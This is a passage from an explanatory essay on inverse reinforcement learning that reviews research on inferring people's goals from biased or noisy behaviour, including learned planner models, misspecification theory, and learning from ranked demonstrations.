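If the learner knows the rewards in some tasks, it can work in two stages. It first trains the network on those tasks to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from the rewards. It then freezes the network and, in the other tasks, adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces what the demonstrator did. Suppose that in the known tasks, the demonstrator keeps stopping at a small reward on the way to a larger one. The network learns to do the same, so when the demonstrator stops somewhere in a new task, the learner can allow for the possibility of a larger reward further on.

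Shah called this version unrealistic because it requires knowing exactly what someone wants. Filan thought some experiments could come close to this by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one, so they are worth exactly twice as much to anyone who maximises expected utility.

When the demonstrator's goals are unknown, the learner first simulates 7,000 optimal policies on random tasks and trains a network to plan as they do, without mistakes. It uses this network to make a first guess at the real demonstrator's rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour more closely.

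The starting point matters because training takes small steps that each reduce the loss. The loss is no lower for the right planner than for the minimiser, but a learner that starts at the optimal planner will probably reach a slightly flawed version of it first.

Filan pointed out that this is an odd way to express an assumption, because its strength depends on the step size and how long training continues. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would probably be easier to control. He had used the starting point because it was the first idea he tried and it seemed to work.

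### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on programs that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and any move could fail and send the program sideways. Five of the programs had a bias:

- a naive hyperbolic discounter;
- a sophisticated one;
- a myopic planner, which saw only nearby rewards;
- an overconfident planner, which expected its moves to succeed more often than they did;
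- an underconfident planner, which expected the reverse.

A sixth program was optimal. Each of the six had two versions, one that always took the action it rated best and one that chose actions with Boltzmann noise.

The learner received 8,000 complete policies from one demonstrator. In the version with known goals, 7,000 came with their reward functions, and the learner had to infer the reward functions for the other 1,000. Shah and colleagues then gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured the true reward it earned as a percentage of the maximum possible. For comparison, they trained networks to plan like an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and used these networks to infer rewards. They also tried an exact planning formula in place of a network.

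The last column below gives the paper's averages over ten runs and all twelve demonstrators. The other two columns average the paper's figures separately for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise.

| How the learner treats the planner | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
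| Learns it from known goals | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learns it with the goals, from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learns it with the goals, without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Uses an exact formula | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

On average, both methods that learned the planner with the help of an extra assumption beat both fixed assumptions. But when the demonstrators had no noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming it was optimal, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. This is probably because the test was forgiving. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator that took a strange route still revealed that square if it eventually reached it.

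Learning from an optimal start therefore gained almost all its advantage by discovering that some demonstrators were noisy. For the demonstrator whose only flaw was noise, it raised the score from 8.5% to 91.3%. But Boltzmann rationality already describes this kind of mistake, and a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 90.7%.

The best evidence that the network learned a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known goals, the learner scored 98.5% for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. Elsewhere, known goals helped surprisingly little. For the overconfident demonstrators, the learner with known goals did worse than the one that started from the optimal planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that not starting from the optimal planner hurt the learner's performance,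 since that planner was a good first guess for most of the demonstrators.

Neural networks also plan imprecisely. For the optimal demonstrator without noise, the exact formula recovered 98.1% of the reward. The learner with known goals recovered 86.9%, and the one with the optimal start recovered 88.5%, according to the column headed "Joint w/ init" in the paper's full results. (The main text gives 86.2% for that algorithm, but the full results list this figure under "Coord w/ init", a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn.)

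Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision "dwarfed" the benefit of learning a bias. Their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. When demonstrators were noisy, the exact formula averaged 48%, far below either learned planner. Real people are noisy as well as biased, so the case for learning the planner is somewhat stronger than Shah and colleagues concluded.

### Better predictions and worse goals

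Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted behaviour. They kept the rewards in a grid the same, moved the walls, and checked how often the learned planner and rewards gave the demonstrator's next action. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator without noise:

| Method | Actions predicted | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and goals together, without an optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
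| Planner and goals together, from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from known goals | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact formula | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that best predicted the actions of all twelve demonstrators recovered almost no usable information about their goals. The exact formula was the best at inferring goals and recovered nearly everything, but it predicted actions little better than a random guess among the five possible ones. Accuracy understates how well a method predicts, because a square often has several equally good actions. An engineer who chose between these methods by testing their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring goals.

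This result goes further than Christiano's objection to accuracy as a test, which concerned mistake models that predict equally well. A method that did not model the goal predicted better than the rest. It also predicted well after the walls moved, so it hadn't simply memorised the demonstrations.

It could do this because nothing forced its rewards to have their usual meaning. When a network learns the planner and the rewards together, the rewards only have to make its own planner predict what the demonstrator will do. A low number might mark where the demonstrator goes, as long as the planner treats low numbers that way. The pair then predicts well, but a different planner that treats the numbers as ordinary rewards will go to the wrong squares. Shah told Filan that a random reward function would also score near zero, because the grids' rewards and penalties roughly balance. Starting from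 the optimal planner gave the numbers their ordinary meaning, though it made prediction worse by nearly nine percentage points in this case.

### Errors that a person keeps repeating

A model can also predict a bias well because someone has given it the goal. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) starts from a weakness of Boltzmann rationality, which treats each choice as random, weighted towards better options, and independent of earlier choices. If a commuter who wants to save time takes the longer route four days in a row, the model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth.

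Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, as before. A person draws one policy, which is more likely to be a good one than a bad one, and then keeps to it. Their early choices therefore help to predict their later ones.

In the example of the commuter choosing between a bridge and a ring road, suppose there are only two possible habits, and the commuter follows theirs on nine days in ten. Given that the commuter wants to save time, the model starts with a 70% chance that the habit is the bridge and a 30% chance that it is the ring road. After the commuter takes the ring road four days in a row, the model puts the probability of the ring-road habit close to 100%, so it gives the ring road a 90% chance on the fifth day. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality, with the same 70% preference for the bridge,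 would still give it 30%.

Real policies cover too many situations to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy. The training favours policies that earn high rewards and differ from each other. In a simple game of fetching apples, one number came to control which way the player went round an obstacle on the way to the tree, and another controlled the way back. From a player's moves so far, the model infers which numbers fit and predicts the rest of the game.

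They tested the new model on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a behavioural clone trained on other people's games, though it had learned about people only from the player it was predicting, in less than three minutes of play. A robot partner trained with the new model also performed better than one trained with Boltzmann rationality, although the "human" in that test was a behavioural clone.

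These results show that people's errors in the game were consistent enough to predict. They don't show that the model can infer what people want, because Laidlaw and Dragan gave it the reward function. The researchers say that one could run the model in reverse to infer rewards, and that its better predictions should lead to better inferences, but they leave this to future work. The grid results are a reason to doubt that better predictions lead to better inferences.

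Repeated behaviour may also reveal less about goals under this model. Suppose a learner initially considers the commuter equally likely to prefer the bridge or the ring road, and a person has a 70% chance of forming a habit of the route they prefer. Four days on the ring road raise the probability that the commuter prefers it to 70%. Another forty days leave it there, because they only confirm a habit the learner had already recognised. An ordinary Boltzmann learner reaches 97% after four days and keeps climbing. If people do form habits, the lower figure is the correct one, and the learner can predict the commuter's route very well but remain unsure whether to change it.

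### Attempts with real people

Later work with real people has mostly combined a hand-written theory with details learned from data. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the smallest such change by replacing the constant β in the Boltzmann formula with a learned function of the situation. A driver could then be reliable at a familiar junction and unreliable at a confusing one. But as long as β is positive, the better option is still more likely, so the model can't describe a turning that most drivers miss. Allowing negative values would fix this, but the model would then once again allow for people who choose the worst option on purpose.

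In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number varies with the situation. They train several policies that share a reward function but look different numbers of steps ahead. Another network then learns which mixture of these policies best matches people's behaviour in each situation.

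They tested this on 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. In episodes the model hadn't seen, it predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing game and 71.8% in the driving game. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. The inferred distances also correlated with participants' reported anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some evidence that they measure something real about people.

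The inferred goals changed much less. Kim and colleagues report that their reward function is consistent with the one the standard method learned. This may be partly because they learn the reward function first, giving every policy equal weight, and only then learn how far ahead people look in each situation. What the model learns about people's foresight therefore improves its predictions but cannot correct the goals it inferred.

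Another recent method infers the bias and takes the goal as given. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who plan as if some objects on the road weren't there. An engineer lists the kinds of object or movement that drivers might be especially likely to notice or miss, and the learner estimates how strong each tendency is. In a simple driving game, the learner estimated a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers usually noticed parked cars whatever their bias, and their behaviour therefore gave little evidence of it.

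Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a learner could mistake inattention for a preference. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then applied an IRL method that modelled the driver as enjoying driving on it. Even after adjusting how much the driver enjoyed ice, how patient the driver was and two kinds of random error, the method couldn't reproduce the driver's routes. Behaviour can therefore rule out some wrong explanations once an engineer has limited the alternatives. Their method for estimating biases also worked in scenes from real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, where about 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate a driver's biases. These drivers were still simulated, and Banerjee and colleagues leave real drivers and unknown goals to future work.

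### Does the verdict of 2019 still hold?

Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need "a middle ground" between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. One of their reasons was that networks planned too imprecisely. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this problem by not learning a planner. They collect behaviour from many tasks with known goals and train a network to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a photograph.

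They reran the grid experiment with 30 trials and the same twelve kinds of demonstrator. Their method came close to the maximum score for all of them and matched or beat the 2019 algorithm with known goals every time. A learner may therefore need no theory of bias when plenty of tasks have known goals.

Schwarzer and colleagues then tested simulated robot arms, using demonstrations that would be useless to an imitator. In one test, the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards an object's goal, without ever picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object, on average, 82% of the way to the goal over an attempt, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

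In another test, the arm always reached for the mirror image of the goal. A learner that simply pooled these demonstrations would infer the wrong goal, however many it had, but one that had seen the same error in tasks with known goals could reverse it. This learner did better with consistent errors than with very noisy ones. A systematic bias can be easier to correct than noise when a learner has known goals for comparison, because the biased behaviour still contains all the information about the goal.

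The method needs many of those goals. For an arm that circled the mirror image of its target, training on 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 scored positions, brought the robot 93% of the way to the goal, compared with 50% for 80 tasks with 100 scored positions each. When the scored positions missed part of the space, the robot sometimes went to places where the inferred reward was wrongly high instead of to the goal.

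A variant of the method learns the best action for each situation instead of the rewards. It worked about as well, and better when there were few training tasks. But Schwarzer and colleagues note that someone must already know the best actions to label them. The variant therefore can't produce a robot that is better than people at the task. The version that learns rewards can, because a person may be able to score a result that they couldn't achieve.

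The 2019 verdict is now less well supported for simulations with known goals. It still holds when the goals are unknown, because no amount of data replaces the assumption that people are roughly competent, and attempts with real people still start from a theory such as limited foresight. By 2020, Shah had become less interested in the question. He told Filan that he mostly agreed with the argument that researchers should use Boltzmann rationality because it assumes so little, and that he wasn't convinced the paper would matter for making advanced AI safe.

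A learner that knows people's goals also has to assume that they plan in the same way everywhere. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible result as it gets more data, provided that the people it later serves behave like those it learned from. With human users, the easiest goals to know are those that an experimenter sets, such as the score in a game. If people are impatient in the game but careful with their savings, a financial assistant trained on the game will correct for impatience that they don't show with money.

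## How much harm does a wrong model of mistakes do?

Every planner that researchers have assumed or trained so far differs from real people in some way, a mismatch statisticians call misspecification. The harm depends more on the kind of error than on its size. A learner can be badly wrong about how careless people are and still work out what they want most, but a slight error about how patient they are can lead it to recommend the opposite of what they want.

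### Why good predictions can hide a wrong goal

When a system only has to predict behaviour, a wrong model does limited damage, because an engineer can compare each prediction with what the person eventually chooses. An inferred goal can't be checked this way, since nobody observes the goal itself. Training adjusts the inferred goal until the predictions fit, so errors in the mistake model become errors in the goal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that such errors hardly matter when inverse reinforcement learning is used only to improve imitation.

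Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner can be wrong about a person's options and information as well as their biases. If a station has no lift but the learner assumes that a commuter in a wheelchair could have taken the train, it may infer that the commuter hates trains. If it doesn't know what information a person had, it may be unable to tell whether someone who takes an ineffective drug believes that it works, picked up the wrong pill, or wants the side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal. Forgetting is particularly awkward to model. A learner that watches someone repeatedly reset forgotten passwords might conclude that the person intends to keep resetting them.

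Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A learner that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that models the plan could predict all of them, but if it gets the timing slightly wrong and misses two days, it scores 98%. Choosing the more accurate learner then means choosing the one that is wrong about the person's goal. The longer the plan, the smaller the share of days on which the two learners' predictions differ.

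Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that understanding a goal should improve predictions in finer detail, such as which chapters a student rereads before an exam, but they don't rely on this. They point out that, at the time, simple models of word sequences predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think that sentences have such structure. They suggest identifying the few predictions that depend most on the goal, like the one for the hundredth day, and concentrating on getting those right.

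The available records make this difficult. Websites mostly hold short snapshots of many people, so people at different stages of the same plan can appear to have different plans. Longer histories have systematic gaps. For example, a log may record a student reading course notes every evening but omit the exam and the internship that followed from it.

### When learning is worse than guessing

*Human irrationality* measures this harm in simulations. The researchers altered the standard equation for optimal planning in eight ways to simulate people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. A learner then inferred each person's goal from their behaviour, and the researchers scored it by its log loss on the true goal. When the learner assumed that a biased person made only random mistakes, its loss could be higher than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial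 guess.

The doughnut shop example shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether someone prefers the café meal or the doughnut. The person can't see as far as the café, so they buy the doughnut whichever they prefer, and the purchase is no evidence of their preference. But the learner assumes that people pick what they prefer 90% of the time. It therefore puts the chance that the person prefers the meal at 10% after one doughnut and about 0.1% after three. If half of such people prefer the meal, the learner's average log loss after three doughnuts is 3.3, compared with 0.69 for a learner that stayed at even odds. Each further doughnut makes the learner more confident and raises its loss.

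A roughly correct model avoided much of this harm. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that treated mistakes as noise. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than the one that treated mistakes as noise. This was true when the simulated people looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed they discounted the future steadily, and also in the reverse case. However, each simulated person had a single known bias, while real people have several at once.

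### Biases that reveal more than rationality

More surprisingly, the same simulations showed that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. For every bias except loss aversion (seven of the eight), there was some strength at which the learner, given enough data, inferred goals better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour.

The explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much the policy reveals about the goal:

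I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π).

Here θ is the goal, H(θ) is the learner's initial uncertainty about it, and H(θ | π) is the uncertainty that remains given the policy π.

Suppose someone likes tea better than water by either one point or two, with even odds. That is one bit of uncertainty. A rational person always picks tea in both cases, so their policy reveals nothing about the margin and the mutual information is zero. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 picks tea 73% of the time if the margin is one point and 88% of the time if it is two. A learner that knows the formula can tell these policies apart, so the mutual information is the full bit. The occasional glass of water shows how strong the preference is. (A single drink reveals less than 0.03 bits, so the learner has to watch for a long time.)

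A driving simulation gave a similar result, though the drivers' choices weren't random. A driver wanted to change lanes between two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their weight, and the learner's log loss was 1.38, about the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and the learner's loss for them was 0.69.

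This extra information has little value while conditions stay the same, because a system could copy a rational person instead. It becomes valuable when conditions change and the system faces a trade-off the person never faced, such as tea at a higher price. But *Human irrationality* cautions that gaining from a bias in this way requires a precise model of it, though a rough model is enough to do better than assuming that mistakes are noise.

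### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate answer this mathematically for the planners that IRL most often assumes. Let g be the planner that people really use and f the one that the learner assumes. People whose true reward function is R* behave as g(R*). With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R_h that explains this behaviour under its own assumption, so that f(R_h) = g(R*). The wrong assumption is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate therefore call f robust to misspecification with g if

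f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

for every pair of reward functions. (They also require that f and g differ, that the learner would find an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that people never behave in a way that f makes impossible.)

The symbol ≡ can stand for either of two standards of equivalence between reward functions. Under the weaker standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies, which is enough for a system that can find the best policy. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters for a system that has to choose between imperfect plans.

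A short lemma then identifies every harmless error. The assumption f is robust to g exactly when g behaves like f applied to an altered reward function that is always equivalent to the original. For example, someone whose β is twice what the learner assumes behaves like the assumed planner with every reward doubled. Doubling the rewards doesn't change how any two policies rank, so the error is harmless.

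The table applies this to the three standard planners. One of them, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
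| Maximum causal entropy | Those that make people act as this planner would for some reward function with the same best policies | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The optimal planner model assumes that the demonstrator always takes one of the best actions for their goal in each situation, so any mistake looks like evidence of a different goal.

Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality does less harm. Suppose a commuter takes the bridge on 70% of days and otherwise picks at random between the ring road and a much slower back lane, with 15% for each. A Boltzmann-rational commuter would take the lane less often than the ring road. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers correctly that the bridge is best, but it also infers that the other two routes are equally good, so if the bridge closes, it is as likely to choose the lane as the ring road. If a hidden sign sends the commuter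 onto the ring road on most days, the learner wrongly infers that the ring road is best.

Skalse and Abate also find that planners whose behaviour leaves less doubt about the goal tend to tolerate fewer errors. If a learner treats every detail of behaviour as evidence, anything its planner gets wrong can mislead it. This is a drawback of the informative biases in *Human irrationality*.

### Slightly wrong about patience or about the world

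None of the three standard planners tolerates any error in the discount factor, the weight a person puts on the next step relative to the current one. Skalse and Abate prove this for a very broad class of planners, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

Suppose two people can take a holiday now and pay for it next year, and both count a point next year as worth 0.95 of a point now. Ann doesn't care about the holiday or the payment, so she is indifferent. Ben would gain 950 points from the holiday now and lose 1,000 points from the payment next year. He is indifferent too, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. If the travel agent adds a gift worth one point, both go.

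Now suppose that they are slightly too impatient, and that the right weight for next year is 0.96. Ann still gains a point by going, but Ben loses nine, because 950 + 1 − 0.96 × 1,000 = −9. Ann and Ben behave identically, so a learner that assumes a weight of 0.96 infers the same goal for both and must be wrong about at least one of them. If the holiday and the payment were a hundred times larger and the gift were still worth one point, Ben would lose 999 points, even though the error in the discount factor would still be 0.01.

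Errors about how the world works have a similar effect. Imagine a boat trip on which tourists expect to see dolphins one time in ten. One tourist values the sailing itself at 9 points, while another cares only about dolphins and values seeing them at 90. Both expect 9 points on average, so both choose the boat over a museum worth 8.5. In fact, dolphins appear on only one trip in twenty, so the boat is still worth 9 points to the first tourist but only 4.5 to the second, who should have gone to the museum. A learner that assumes the tourists know the true odds can't be right about both.

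These results change little if we restrict the goals that people might have or build a preference for some goals into the algorithm. But they do depend on watching people in one fixed environment. Offering Ben the holiday for free, for example, would quickly distinguish him from Ann.

### Measuring how wrong the goal is

The 2023 analysis counts two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a trivial error and a disastrous one both count as failures. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance d. An assumption f is now ε-robust to g if

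f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε,

along with adapted versions of the other conditions. The learner can be wrong, but only by a limited amount.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions in ways that ignore differences with no effect on the ranking of policies. Euclidean distance doesn't ignore them, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards for each outcome. It can be enormous when one reward function is a thousand times the other, even though both rank all policies in the same order. It can also be tiny when two reward functions lead to opposite behaviour, as when one gives the bridge 0.001 points and the other gives it −0.001.

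They report that, even with the finer measure, very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

The Boltzmann formula shows one way this could happen. If a commuter takes the bridge on 99.8% of days and the ring road and the back lane on 0.1% each, the learner infers that the ring road and the lane are equally good. Another commuter takes the ring road just as often but the lane only once in a million days. Because the formula depends on ratios of probabilities, the learner infers that this commuter prefers the ring road to the lane as strongly as the bridge to the ring road. The two commuters behave differently on about one day in a thousand. If the mistake model is wrong about how often people make such rare choices, the learner may misjudge every option except their favourite.

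### A bound on the damage

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it begins with a theorem as pessimistic as any of these. The theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every situation and for every goal, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one. Even so, using the assumed model to infer this demonstrator's goal gives a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

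In their illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. People with a low goal tend to choose low numbers, and people with a high goal tend to choose high ones. The people with the lowest goals also have a quirk, a fondness for a tiny range of numbers next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, they rarely choose a number in it, so a model that omits the quirk is almost perfect. But if the learner sees only one choice and it falls in that range, the learner infers a goal near 1 when the true goal is near 0.

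Hong and colleagues think that this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the recorded actions are. They rule it out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action, plotted against the goal, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Each action then points to one region of possible goals, and goals further away explain it less and less well. Under this assumption, they prove that

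average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the model's, averaged over the situations that the person visits.

With unlimited data, a learner that chose the true goal would predict worse than a perfect model by exactly D. It chooses a different goal only if that goal predicts better, and the improvement can't exceed D. Log-concavity means that a goal at distance x from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least (c/2)·x². So if the true goal is at distance x from the chosen one, (c/2)·x² can't exceed D, which gives the bound. The bound is weak when c is small, because behaviour then hardly varies with the goal and a small modelling error can move the learner's answer a long way.

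Log-concavity can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is then consistent with two separate ranges of values for the goal.

Tests of this relationship in larger grids used simulated people who could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or continue past lava to one worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some people underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. In every grid, when the learner's model of these people was only slightly wrong, the value it inferred for the distant square was also only slightly wrong.

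The same was true of Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. For a test with human data, ten people played the game, and a behavioural clone of their combined play served as the demonstrator. These players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the clone. As the model came closer to the clone, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sudden failures.

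The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. Each step mixed in more of the exact policy that had produced the data, so the model was certain to end up correct. A psychologist improving a theory of human error has no such guarantee, and fixing one flaw in the theory might expose another.

### Why the conclusions differ

Skalse and Abate criticise this analysis for measuring error by the ordinary distance between lists of rewards, assuming that one goal fits the data better than all others, and not establishing whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations.

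I think the assumption of a single best-fitting goal explains most of the disagreement. Ann and Ben can't both exist in Lunar Lander, because the only unknown is the position of the landing pad, and no two positions produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones in which large rewards and penalties cancel out. They say that restricting the possible goals hardly changes their 2023 results, but by the standard used in those results, getting the landing pad's position wrong by a centimetre is a failure.

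Even where the optimistic bound holds, it can be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence D to

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. Take values like those in their grids, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98. If the real one is 0.97, the formula allows D to be as high as 500, which is no practical limit. The measured errors were far smaller, so the reassurance comes from the experiments more than from the theorem.

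The hopeful results therefore apply best to narrow tasks, where an engineer knows how the world works and only a few parameters of the goal are unknown, while the pessimistic results describe a learner trying to find out everything a person cares about. Watching people in several environments can make this broader problem more like the narrow one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity in the reward function. Those proofs assume that the learner has the correct model of how the person plans.

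### When the less accurate model is safer

An engineer who can't be sure which model is right needs to know which wrong one does less harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions a robot could make about a person demonstrating a task: that the person is literal and just does the task, or that the person is pedagogic and chooses actions that will teach the robot what they want. The literal model was simpler and less accurate, but more robust.

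The argument is that a robot that expects no teaching does at least as well with someone who teaches well as with a literal person, because good teaching makes the person's goal clearer. A robot that expects teaching can do worse with a literal person, because it reads messages into details that mean nothing. For example, if someone walks round a flowerbed only because they were already on that side, the robot may infer that they were showing it to keep off the flowers.

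### More demonstrations of the same mistake

Collecting more data is the usual remedy for an unreliable estimate, but it doesn't correct a wrong model. Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses the conditions in which an expert demonstrates, such as the state of the road in a driving simulator. Choosing well reduces the number of demonstrations it needs. For an expert who doesn't quite fit the learner's model, they prove a bound of the form

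shortfall ≲ K/N + ε,

where ≲ ignores constant and logarithmic factors. The shortfall is the reward that a system loses by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one. N is the number of demonstrations, K depends on the task, and ε is the expert's own shortfall, which is the reward they lose by not acting as the model says someone with their goals would. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but ε stays the same.

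If the learner is only wrong about how random the expert is, ε grows with the square of the error, so being wrong by a factor of two does up to 100 times as much harm as being wrong by 10%. The harm arises because the system in this analysis acts with as much randomness as the learner assumed, so a wrong scale for the rewards changes what it does. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β does no harm applies to a system that simply takes the best action, which doesn't depend on the scale.

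The bound assumes that the expert behaves exactly as the learner's model would with slightly different goals, and that these goals stay the same in all the conditions the learner can choose. This generous assumption fits someone who has slightly misunderstood the task, but not someone whose mistakes change with the conditions. Even under this assumption, the bound only limits the learner's shortfall to roughly the expert's own, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform the expert.

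## What evidence besides demonstrations exposes mistakes?

Other kinds of evidence can correct a wrong model of mistakes when more demonstrations can't. Timing the routes might show that the ring road takes ten minutes longer than the bridge, and a commuter who compares two journeys afterwards may say that the quicker one was better. With either kind of evidence, a learner no longer has to work out from the driving alone which trips were errors, but it has to make a different assumption, such as that time is what the commuter cares about, or that the commuter is better at comparing journeys than at making them.

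### Learning from ranked attempts

People can often tell which of two attempts went better, even at tasks they do badly. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this ability in a method called T-REX. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network then learns a reward for each situation, so that the demonstrations with higher ranks earn higher totals. For each pair in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the loss is

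loss = −log [exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))],

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards that the network gives them. If the network gives the worse demonstration 2 points and the better one 3, it assigns a 73% probability to the correct order and the loss is 0.31. If it gives them the opposite scores, the loss is 1.31. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the ranking instead of the driving. So T-REX does contain a mistake model, but it concerns how people judge attempts and not how they make them.

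The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the learned rewards. The resulting policy can surpass the best demonstration because the network can score attempts that nobody made. Suppose a new driver's three journeys took 45, 40 and 35 minutes, and the driver ranks the shortest one best. A network that learns to reward shorter journeys will give a 20-minute journey a higher score than any of them. Standard IRL would instead look for a reward function that makes all three journeys seem nearly optimal.

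Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and simulated robots. The robot demonstrations came from programs at different stages of training. For one running robot, they trained T-REX on only the worst 9 to 24 of about 100 attempts. To get more examples from so few demonstrations, they compared thousands of random pairs of short clips, assuming a clip from a better attempt is usually better. The trained policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

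In the robot tests, the rankings came from the true scores, so no human judgement was involved. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX also works when the rankings are considerably noisy. It can even be trained without a judge, by using a novice's practice attempts and treating later ones as better. But consistent errors are harder to deal with than noise. If people consistently rank showy driving above safe driving, T-REX learns to prefer showy driving.

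A ranking also can't show which of two things matters if they always change together. If the new driver braked harder on the quicker journeys, the network may learn to reward hard braking.

A companion paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), explains why rankings help. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes any demonstration look optimal, but it scores every attempt equally, so a single strict comparison rules it out. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, seven random, correct comparisons are enough to eliminate about 99% of the possible weights, though they acknowledge that nobody can draw such comparisons at random in practice.

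They also found a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

room for improvement > planning error + 2ε/(1 − γ).

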